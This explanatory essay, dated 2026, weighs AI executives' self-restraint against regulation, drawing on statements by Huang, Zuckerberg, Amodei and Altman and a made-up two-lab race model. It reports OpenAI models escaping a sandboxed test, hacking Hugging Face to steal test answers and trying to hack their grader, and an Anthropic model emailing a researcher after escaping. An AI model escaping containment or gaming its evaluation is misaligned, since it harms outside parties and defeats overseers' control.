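# Personal Responsibility of AI Executives as an Alternative to Regulation

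## What the dispute is about and how it arose

Several of the people who run the largest artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that the systems they are building could escape human control, yet they are still building them. The dispute is over whether the executive's own restraint or the law should come first. One camp holds that a chief executive who sees a danger already has the power to act on it, and should do so before asking a legislature to bind everybody else. The other camp holds that a company slowing down alone lets its rivals take the lead, so the state has to set the pace for all of them. In September 2026 the chief executives began to quarrel openly about this, and the President of the United States took a side.

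The dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them are called frontier developers, or labs. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which Elon Musk heads. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang is among the most vocal opponents of a slowdown, sells the chips that labs use to train and run their models, so it has its own commercial interest in how fast they develop AI.

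A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or an executive that no authority can enforce as such. Anthropic made one in September 2026 when it promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a plan to give the assessors offices, access badges and company laptops. If Anthropic later took back the badges, the promise itself would give no regulator the power to make the company reissue them.

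An enforceable rule is a legal duty backed by a body that can inspect, order or punish. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed such a body, an international authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment (quoted in Prakash, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai are now begging governments*).

Liability is the duty to answer in court for harm, either in a civil case, where the injured party sues for compensation, or in a criminal case, where the state prosecutes. People who say that existing liability will keep AI companies careful are therefore also relying on the state, through its courts. Liability usually takes effect after the damage, whereas a regulation can require a test or forbid a release before any harm occurs.

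### Three senses of responsibility

"Personal responsibility" can mean moral, corporate or legal responsibility, and speakers in this debate slide between them.

In the moral sense, responsibility means self-restraint, so an executive who thinks a system is dangerous ought to hold it back without being made to. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make sure it was safe and secure, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). By his account, Meta simply judged the delay to be right. The example's weakness is that the people who chose to delay the agent also decided when the delay had been long enough.

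Corporate responsibility means the executive answers to somebody within the company, normally a board of directors that can reject a plan or dismiss the executive who proposed it. In August 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). On paper, a chief executive under this arrangement can no longer settle these questions alone.

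Legal responsibility means that someone can sue or prosecute the executive. A court might order a chief executive to compensate people harmed by an AI system out of the executive's own money. This personal liability differs from company liability, under which the company pays from its own funds and the person who made the decision may lose no money. Most of what politicians and executives have said about liability in this dispute concerns companies. President Trump said on 14 September 2026 that the United States already had the means to regulate and prosecute AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. Zuckerberg likewise spoke of the "significant liability" that AI companies face.

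Zuckerberg's post shows how easily the senses of responsibility are confused. He wrote that each lab has both "the responsibility and incentive" to go at whatever pace safe training demands, and he gave liability as one of the incentives. That combines a moral duty, a commercial motive and a legal threat, and attaches all three to the lab without naming the person who runs it. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that labs can set their own pace and must be held accountable (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). His remark could mean accountable to customers, to a board or to a judge, which would lead to very different arrangements.

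### Acting before the law, or instead of it

The weak claim that executives should act before new laws are in place also needs to be separated from the strong claim that their acting makes new laws unnecessary.

Altman has made the weak claim, which is compatible with wanting strict regulation. ABC News reported that in September 2026 he welcomed the idea of a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust waiver. Such a waiver would let competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar position in practice, committing his company to embedded evaluators at once and calling for government regulation in the same essay.

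Huang has made the strong version of the claim. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he told the audience at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, on 15 September. He argued that a company should pause to fix a problem when it notices one in its product, and otherwise move as fast as it can. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presents his position alongside Zuckerberg's, which relies on pressure from customers who will not want agents that disobey them. The two positions are close but not identical. Zuckerberg's post opposed a coordinated slowdown, and someone could agree with that and still want a law requiring safety tests.

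Three years earlier, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had taken a position between self-restraint and law. Prakash reported in May 2023 that Schmidt would prefer the leading companies to agree among themselves to avoid "a race to the bottom". Such an agreement is more demanding than self-restraint because each company must trust the others to keep it, but it is weaker than law because nobody could compel a signatory to comply. Schmidt objected to "premature" regulation, which taken literally is an objection to its timing.

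The weak claim can also serve as a test of sincerity. On 12 September, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. In a post reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he wrote that a refusal would show that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that rules are bent to suit the companies that are supposed to obey them. A lab that declines the dare looks insincere, but accepting it gives the lab's critics an argument that law is unnecessary.

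The dare leaves out the possibility that a lab's leaders sincerely want everyone to slow down but judge that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry in these terms in July, reporting a growing consensus that a slowdown might be needed and that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

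Recent acts of self-restraint by AI labs are good evidence for the weak claim but much weaker evidence for the strong one. OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 over cybersecurity concerns, while still planning to release it, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that Anthropic recently delayed the start of pre-training, the first long stage in making a model, by six weeks for its next system. These cases show that a lab can slow its own work without an order from anyone. The strong claim would require every lab to hold back when the danger called for it, including labs whose leaders see no danger, and to keep holding back while a competitor caught up, and a six-week pause tests very little of this.

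### The Hugging Face incident

The argument became urgent in July 2026 after an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available AI models and materials for testing them. On 16 July the company announced that an attacker had broken into its systems earlier that week. It believed the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, a system that carries out a long task without step-by-step human direction, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said that the attack had come from its own models.

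*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful public model, and a stronger unreleased one. OpenAI ran the test without the guardrails that normally limit such behaviour, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the test's solutions from a database there. OpenAI detected the intrusion and contacted Hugging Face, which had by then found and contained it. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted Altman describing the episode as "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

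OpenAI said the models had gone to extreme lengths in pursuit of a narrow goal, a good result on the test. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Kahn and Forlini that such models are "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable". If OpenAI is right, a careful company can fix its test environment, as OpenAI said it would do even if that slowed its research, but if Yampolskiy is right, the only adequate self-restraint would be to stop building models of this kind. Earlier the same week, OpenAI had said that the unreleased model had escaped from other closed test environments, though without entering another company's systems. Anthropic had also reported that its Mythos model once got out of a test environment and emailed a researcher.

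The harm occurred during an internal safety test, not because of a decision to release a dangerous product, and one of the two models had never been on the market. An executive who promised only to withhold unsafe models from customers would have kept that promise. To cover this case, self-restraint would have to extend to how a lab trains and tests its systems, which outsiders can rarely see.

One company's caution also made it harder for another to defend itself. Hugging Face first tried using a model from a leading American lab, but the model's guardrails got in the way of its response team, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

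### Chronology

- In May 2023 Altman called for governments to manage the risk of "superintelligence" together, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, wrote that AI was too important not to regulate. Prakash also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google, asking for self-restraint: companies should not scale their systems up further until they understood whether they could control them.

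- On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. By 30 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition that urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, Axios reported.

- On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gave his reason as a concern that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly; he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported.

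- On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models, and Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed its direction within nine hours. Amodei named the Hugging Face incident as one of the things that had persuaded him, according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

- On 14 September Trump called the risks of AI a "hoax" and said that he himself was a sufficient guardrail, as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, wrote that Trump had recast the safety debate in starkly personal terms.

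- On 15 September Huang rejected new laws and Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown.

- On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they undertook to police themselves.

- On 30 November leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on AI within hours of one another, in separate statements. Amodei asked for legislation, including government authority to block the training or release of a model. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

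Sacks responded to the November statements much as he had to the September ones. He wrote that Amodei's plan was regulatory capture, because large labs could absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the makers of small custom models could not. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

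## The case that AI executives should act first and need no new rules

Jensen Huang made his fullest case against new AI rules in an interview with podcast host Ezra Klein that the New York Times published on 23 September 2026. Klein asked what a lab should do if its own staff did not know how to align a model, that is, keep it within limits people would accept while it pursues its goal. Huang replied, "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

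In this argument, personal responsibility mainly means self-restraint. Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Donald Trump all also rely on the law in case self-restraint fails, but they speak of companies facing lawsuits or prosecution. Huang mentioned criminal liability without saying whether a company or a person would bear it.

### Five premises

None of the three has set the argument out from start to finish. Put together, their remarks yield five premises.

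1. The executive controls whether a system goes on sale. Huang and Zuckerberg both assert this.
2. The executive, with the company's engineers, knows the system better than any official could. Huang and Zuckerberg rely on this more than they state it. Elon Musk, who supports a slowdown, has stated the part about officials openly.
3. Customers and the threat of liability already reward care. Zuckerberg puts most weight on this, and Huang agrees about the market.
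4. Existing law can punish a careless company. Trump and Huang assert this.
5. Some of the people asking for new rules want relief from old ones. This is Huang's charge.

The conclusion is that an executive who thinks a system unsafe should hold it back now, and that legislators need add nothing.

The claim that executives control what they launch is the easiest to accept. "These are companies with agency," Huang told Klein, as quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026). He said that if he believed a product was unsafe, it was entirely within his power not to launch it, and he rejected the idea that the American public was pushing labs to launch untested products. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that he compared the labs to a carmaker that knows its new car is unsafe. Zuckerberg (2026) made the same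 point in his post of 15 September, writing that every lab has "the ability to take its own actions" to train its models safely. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported on 26 September that he still thought companies could pause by themselves over safety concerns.

An executive who warns the public about a model and then releases it cannot claim that nobody could have stopped the release. Klein responded by citing a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees described intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Huang rejected the premise. Whether he was right depends on how strong that pressure is, but an executive under strong pressure can still decide not to release a model, even if doing so hurts the company.

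The claim about knowledge rests on Huang's view that safety is an engineering problem. He told Klein that the Hugging Face incident had exposed problems with containment, which means isolating an agent properly while testing it, and alignment, which for Huang means giving the software a goal and forbidding some of the routes to it. If those are the problems, the engineers who built the agent are best placed to solve them. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported Musk's version of the claim, that an official without deep technical understanding would find it hard to judge whether a model should be released.

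Musk drew a different conclusion from doubts about officials' competence. He wanted competitors to have a week or two to review each new model, because they have the knowledge and a reason to keep one another honest. So someone can doubt that officials are competent and still not want to leave the decision to the company that stands to profit from the release.

The premise that the people who run the labs know their systems best is awkward for Huang, because it implies that their warnings should count for something. Dario Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' blasts data center opposition* (2026). Huang dismisses warnings on that scale. He told Klein that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of societal destruction was not grounded in science, and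 recalled that Hinton had once advised people to stop training radiologists, which proved to be bad advice. The radiologist example shows that an expert on a technology can be poor at forecasting its effects, which is a reason to doubt predicted dates and percentages. It gives much less reason to doubt a lab's report of what its own model has already done, such as the report of the Hugging Face incident.

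### Customers, courts and the president

Zuckerberg wrote that trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that distinguish AI agents. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he predicted. On this view, competition speeds up progress on safety because customers will choose the lab with the most obedient agent. He named liability as a second incentive and offered the delay of Muse as proof that a company can act on both, writing, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

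Companies probably do have an incentive to fix faults that users notice. Somebody whose agent books the wrong flight or deletes a folder will try another company's agent. But customers reward an agent for serving them, and many of the feared harms fall on other people. An agent that helps its user break into a stranger's computer has done what the user asked, and the stranger, who isn't a customer, can't take their business elsewhere. For such harms, Zuckerberg has to rely on liability, so his case depends on how well courts can make labs pay.

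Huang and Trump rely on the courts more directly. "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," Huang told Klein. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported that Trump has said existing criminal and civil law can handle concerns about AI. Trump repeated the point on 19 September while promising to create an "AI Force". Ma (2026), in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, quotes his pledge not to "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Hong noted that the force would be modelled on the Space Force and come with an AI "czar", though Trump gave no name or date.

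Trump has also made a different claim, that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. AP reported his boast that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. It also reported a temporary government ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models and a Pentagon attempt to label the company a security risk. These episodes fit badly with the rest of the argument, because stopping something that is only potentially bad means acting before any harm, which is what supporters of regulation want the state to be able to do. But under Trump's version, the protection depends on the judgment of whoever is president, and a company cannot look up beforehand what it must do to comply. It also takes the decision away from AI executives, who Huang argued should make it.

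### Who wants relief, and who profits

Huang made his charge about the labs' motives in a CBS interview broadcast on 20 September. He urged viewers to read between the lines of the labs' appeals and said, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." According to Dina, Huang told Klein three days later that it was new to him for chief executives to ask the government to relax antitrust and product liability rules before they would set their own pace.

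Huang has a case on antitrust, because Amodei's plan includes coordination between competing labs with the government's help, and competition law might otherwise forbid some of it. His accusation about product liability is harder to match to anything the labs have proposed. Huamani's account of the Anthropic and OpenAI plans includes no such request. Huang also told CBS that the labs were not really asking for more laws, which is wrong. Days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, with common testing, independent assessment and clear rules for reporting incidents. These would be new duties, even if they are unwise or self-serving.

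Trump also questioned the labs' motives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He assumed that the rules would ruin the companies that asked for them. If the companies can survive the rules, as OpenAI presumably believes of its own proposals, their request is not mysterious.

Critics can also point to the financial interests of Huang and Zuckerberg. Nvidia is the most valuable company in the world, and Hong noted that its market value has risen with demand for AI. TechSpot observed that the company has benefited from the race to build more powerful models. TechRadar's *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview* objects that Huang, whose company supplies the industry's hardware, firmly favors fast development with little or no regulation. Even his support for safety work could bring Nvidia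 sales. *Jensen Huang* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum user's summary of a CNBC interview, credits Nvidia with two products for controlling agents: OpenShell, free software for containing them, and Sentry, a chip for monitoring them.

Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, read Zuckerberg's post as part of an effort to keep Meta from being held back while it catches up with its competitors. That is plausible, although the effect on Meta would depend on the kind of slowdown. A limit on everyone's training would tend to keep Meta behind, whereas a limit on only the most capable models might give it time to draw level.

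A speaker's interest in the outcome does not refute the argument. A chip seller can be right that a lab is free to withhold a model, and anyone can check that claim without trusting him. If an interest were enough to dismiss a position, Huang's remark about "ulterior reasons" would apply to Amodei and Altman too, since they also run companies that rules would affect, and readers would have to dismiss everyone in the industry. Interest matters when readers have to take a speaker's word for something, as they do when Zuckerberg says Meta delayed Muse for safety and not because it was unfinished, or when Huang describes how labs divide their effort. Those statements need support from someone with less at stake.

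### What Huang concedes

Huang does not say that the labs are doing well enough now. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, or checking that a design behaves as it should, and about 20% into design. He said most AI labs put 80% into making their models more capable. He expects that balance to flip and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. According to 冷眸, Huang explains the present imbalance by saying that the labs began as research organisations whose first problem was to make AI useful at all, and are only now becoming companies that engineer products.

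This is a large concession from someone who wants labs to move fast. A lab that went from spending 20% of its resources on checking to 80%, with the same staff and computers, would have a quarter of its former resources left for capability. Huang would probably reply that resources will grow and that safety is part of progress. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he has called the choice between speed and safety a false one. But the reallocation he wants is close to what some labs mean by pacing, and he expects it to happen without anyone requiring it.

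The comparison with chips is also limited because engineers verify a chip against a specification that states what the circuit should do for a given input. Huang himself explains alignment problems as an agent taking the most direct route to a goal that people have defined incompletely. Checking a system is much harder when nobody has written down everything it must not do. More effort on verification would still help, but it is unlikely to give an AI lab the confidence that a chip designer gets from the same share of the budget.

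Huang also backed third-party safety auditors, citing the independent auditors used in finance. Zuckerberg agrees up to a point. He called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and said Meta already uses them in several areas. The comparison with finance helps Huang less than it seems to, because the law requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to have independent auditors. Carmakers, his other example, must meet federal safety standards, and a regulator can order them to recall a car. Executives in both industries exercise judgment within the kind of rules he says AI does not need.

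冷眸 also reports that Huang wants the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety, because unsafe work on either side could hurt everyone. He thus accepts that one country's care may not be enough, but he does not accept the same reasoning for companies, and expects each to look after itself.

In his last and starkest concession, Huang told Klein that if labs say there is no way to contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down", because the harm to humanity would be too great. When Klein asked about a company that had lost control of the technology it was developing, Huang promised to close Nvidia if that happened there. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, stressed that Huang is not opposed to regulation as such. TechSpot reconciled this with his rejection of new laws by explaining that he wants the authorities to use existing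 laws when a company causes damage or releases a product irresponsibly.

### Four statements in ten days

Some coverage presented Huang as having hardened his position between August and September. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasted two of his remarks. Huang first said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. He later told CBS that there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030 and that the industry should go as fast as it could, regardless of anyone else.

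The August date appears to be a mistake. Huang made the earlier remark at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, where Trump phoned him on stage. Basu and AP both date that call to Monday 14 September. CBS released its excerpt on 18 September, so the supposed change took four days, not several weeks.

Between the two, at Dreamforce on 15 September, Huang combined both ideas, calling for a pause if there is a safety problem and for running fast otherwise. The longer CBS interview also included a qualification missing from the excerpt's headline. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) led with going "as fast as we can", and Hong quotes him as adding "but not faster than we should". Five days after the excerpt, Huang made the remark about shutting labs down, his strongest statement yet in favour of restraint.

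Huang's rule barely changed across these ten days. Each time he said that a company should stop if its product is unsafe and go fast if it is not. But his language about the danger hardened. At the All-In Summit he declined to use Trump's word "hoax" and said only that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science. By 18 September he was putting the probability at zero, and by 23 September he was calling the fears a "distraction". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) contrasts that word with the warnings that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving the United Nations.

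The change matters because his rule only takes effect when an executive believes there is a danger. An executive who sincerely accepts the rule but puts the chance of catastrophe at zero will never have a reason under it to pause. Zero is also a surprising estimate from someone who says that estimates like Hinton's lack a scientific basis. If the evidence cannot support 10%, it is hard to see how it supports 0%, although ruling out the end of the world by 2030 is a much smaller claim than ruling it out altogether.

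### Who closes a lab that will not close itself

"We have to shut the labs down" doesn't specify who "we" are. Huang's promise about Nvidia suggests that he expects the company to close itself. That would be hard for a chief executive, who would have to announce that the firm's central project had failed and could not be repaired, then close a business that may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Some executives might do it, but a public promise to do so would only be a voluntary commitment.

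The lab itself decides whether it has reached this point. When Klein pressed Huang on the OpenAI case, Huang separated two situations, by 冷眸's account. If a lab understands what went wrong but hasn't yet solved it, it has an engineering problem and should find the root cause and improve its process. It should close only if it says that its experiments cannot be contained at all. After almost any escape, engineers can find a cause, such as a misconfigured network or a flaw in the software that isolated the model, and can honestly say that they are fixing it. A lab could therefore go through a long series of escapes, each with its own explanation, without ever having to say that it cannot contain its experiments.

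Huang could also mean that the government would close the lab. Officials would then need a way to find out that containment had failed, a standard for judging how bad the failure was, and the power to order a halt. Together these would amount to an enforceable rule, so Huang would have conceded the main point to his opponents.

A defender could answer that the state already has such powers. The best example is the temporary ban on an Anthropic model, which shows that Washington can stop a model in at least some circumstances without a new AI law. Courts can also sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous activity, but somebody has to bring the case and prove the danger, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the lab. The ban is also weak evidence that officials would act against any lab that lost control of its experiments, because it applied to only one company, at a time when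 that company had what AP calls an uncomfortable relationship with the administration.

### Not shipping and not testing

Klein's most damaging reply, which 冷眸 records, was that the system in the Hugging Face incident was still experimental. The break-in happened during an internal test, so obeying "don't ship" would not have prevented it.

Huang saw the gap and responded that containment and isolation come first, and that a system should have no contact with the outside world until it is ready. This rule is better than the one about shipping, but the five premises support it less well.

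Chief executives have less control over testing than over releases. A release is a single dated decision that normally needs the chief executive's approval, while testing consists of many smaller decisions, most of which staff make without consulting the chief executive. Knowledge is also less certain in testing, because a lab may be wrong about its own test environment, as OpenAI was. Customers cannot reward care that they never see, so Zuckerberg's market incentive hardly applies to testing. They may even prefer a company that tests quickly and ships sooner.

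Existing law still applies. The victim of a break-in can in principle sue, whether or not the software that did it was for sale. But if Huang wants someone to apply that law to a lab whose agents cause damage, the most obvious claim belongs to Hugging Face, which Nvidia now owns. The lab it would sue relies on Nvidia's chips.

"Don't ship until it is safe" also relies on testing, which creates its own risk. To learn whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a lab has to let it try, often with the usual guardrails off, as OpenAI did. More capable models need stronger containment, but the lab has to run the test to find out how capable the model is. The tenfold growth in evaluation that Huang expects would therefore mean many more tests of the kind OpenAI's models escaped from. Labs should not test less, since an untested model is worse, but they should check their containment before a test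 begins, preferably with help from someone who did not build it. Huang's auditors could do this if they inspected test environments as well as finished products, but in Dina and 冷眸's account of his views, he did not propose giving them the power to stop a test.

The same gap exists when labs use models internally. Klein asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Huang replied that computing has always worked this way, with software helping to design the computers that run the next generation of software. He agreed that the loop is getting faster. He again relied on the release process as the safeguard, because businesses will not accept software that changes without warning. But a lab could use an unreleased model to develop its successor, and repeat this several times, before customers had any chance to reject a product.

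Zuckerberg's position goes further here than Huang's because it limits what happens inside the lab, before there is a product to release. He wrote that Meta has committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement, and that other labs can do the same. But Meta itself measures whether it is keeping this promise, and it remains free to use the rest of its computing power for the race.

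## Why executives who warn of danger keep building

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman do not deny that they could hold a model back, but they answer Huang that one company holding back would achieve little while its rivals carried on. Responsibility here is meant in the moral sense of self-restraint, and they and Huang disagree about how much an executive who sees a danger can do alone.

### The executives' own account

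In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. Huang regards this recursive self-improvement as ordinary computing. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which, by Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe.

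He also explained why he had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners first proposed in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to work on, and he thinks that even one or two more years of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

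Amodei's September plan has three steps. Each lab admits embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting evaluators. Evaluators can report whether a lab is keeping its promises, but their presence does not slow it down, so the plan makes the slowdown depend on others.

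In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation and listing steps Anthropic had already taken towards it. He still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He and Huang therefore agree about what a lab should do if it concludes that its work cannot be made safe, but disagree about what it should do if it thinks the work can be made safe but the industry is moving too fast to make it safe.

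In the November essay, Amodei argues for a "Race to the Top", in which one lab's good practice spreads because staff and customers reward it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This argument is in tension with the rest of his case, because if the effect is as strong as he thinks, other labs might also imitate one that slowed down alone. But slowing down would probably put a lab at a greater disadvantage. Publishing safety research helps a company recruit and gives away little, whereas a long delay gives rivals time to overtake it. Amodei concedes that the leading lab has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by leading.

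Altman's position has been less settled. In July he told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development, Axios reported. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), published in early September, he criticised both blind optimism and "doomerism" that serves a wish for power or control. He also said that when he first testified to Congress in 2023, he expected it to pass a basic framework for advanced AI, but it never did. His later remark that OpenAI need not wait for legislation came after three years of waiting for that framework.

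*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employee letter that Klein raised with Huang, applies the argument about competitive pressure to countries as well as companies. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

The name "employee letter" is slightly misleading, because Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Some of the signatories therefore set, or help to set, the pace that the letter describes. Their signatures are good evidence of what senior people at the labs believe, but these signatories are also describing a pressure that excuses their own conduct. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added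 that he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### An invented example: two labs in a race

People who agree about the size of a danger can disagree about what one lab should do. Suppose there are only two labs and, to use made-up numbers, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both race and 2% if both slow down. The effect of one lab slowing down alone depends on where the danger comes from.

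The danger might come from the race itself. Both labs are hurrying towards a system that nobody can control, and the catastrophe happens when either one gets there. If one lab slows down, the other arrives almost as soon, so the risk falls only to 9%.

The risk might instead come from each lab's own accidents, such as a model escaping from a badly isolated test. In that case, each lab adds about 5 percentage points to the risk if it races and about 1 point if it goes slowly. If one slows down and the other does not, the total is about 6%.

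| | Danger from the race | Danger from each lab's accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs race | 10% | 10% |
| One lab slows down | 9% | 6% |
| Both labs slow down | 2% | 2% |

An executive might consider the sales lost by slowing down to be as bad as a 3-point rise in the risk. With the same values, that executive would find slowing down unilaterally worthwhile if accidents are the danger, because it removes 4 points of risk, but not if the race is the danger, because it removes only 1.

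Huang treats safety as a matter of each company's engineering and mostly argues as if accidents were the danger. Amodei and the letter's signatories are more worried about the race between labs. There is evidence for both concerns. In the Hugging Face incident, one company's test environment failed, and better isolation there would have prevented it, whatever its rivals were doing. Recursive self-improvement looks more like a race, because a lab that declines to automate its research cannot stop the others from automating theirs. The two dangers overlap, since a lab in a hurry will probably have more accidents.

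Huang's advice would also achieve less per lab if there were more labs. If there were five equal labs and the danger came from accidents, each would add 2 percentage points of risk when racing and 0.4 when going slowly. One lab slowing down alone would lower the risk only from 10% to 8.4%, a much smaller drop than with two labs. The advice would still work if every lab followed it.

A lab that slows down alone could increase the risk if it was the most careful one and its staff and customers moved to a less careful rival. Anthropic has justified its existence in roughly this way. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company called its work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, labs focused on safety should be at the frontier. This may be right about Anthropic, but every lab can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, they will all race.

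The example also suggests what outside help the labs would need. Suppose again that the danger comes from the race, and that slowing down is as bad for each executive as 3 percentage points of added risk. Once one lab has slowed down, the other can reduce the risk from 9% to 2% by following. That 7-point reduction outweighs the 3-point loss, so the executives don't need anyone to punish them. Each only needs to know that the other really is slowing down, which embedded evaluators might be able to confirm.

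The result changes if a lab that keeps racing while its rival slows down also wins a market lead worth, say, 5 points to its executive. Racing then saves the executive 3 points and gains 5, and the total of 8 exceeds the 7 points of safety given up. Both executives will race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Axios described this prisoner's dilemma in July. Evaluators alone cannot solve it, because each executive would break the agreement even when certain that the other was keeping it.

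### What happened when labs held back alone

Two episodes in 2026 tested the claim about competitive pressure. On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

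Withholding Mythos from most customers does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much commercially. It took in more than $11.5 billion between April and June, the quarter in which it held the model back, while OpenAI took in $6.7 billion, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese financial news service Yicai. But Anthropic had other models to sell, and news that a company's model is too dangerous to release is also good publicity. Its lead was probably also large enough for it to wait nine weeks and stay in front. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), judged the model's ability to exploit flaws to be about seven months ahead of trend.

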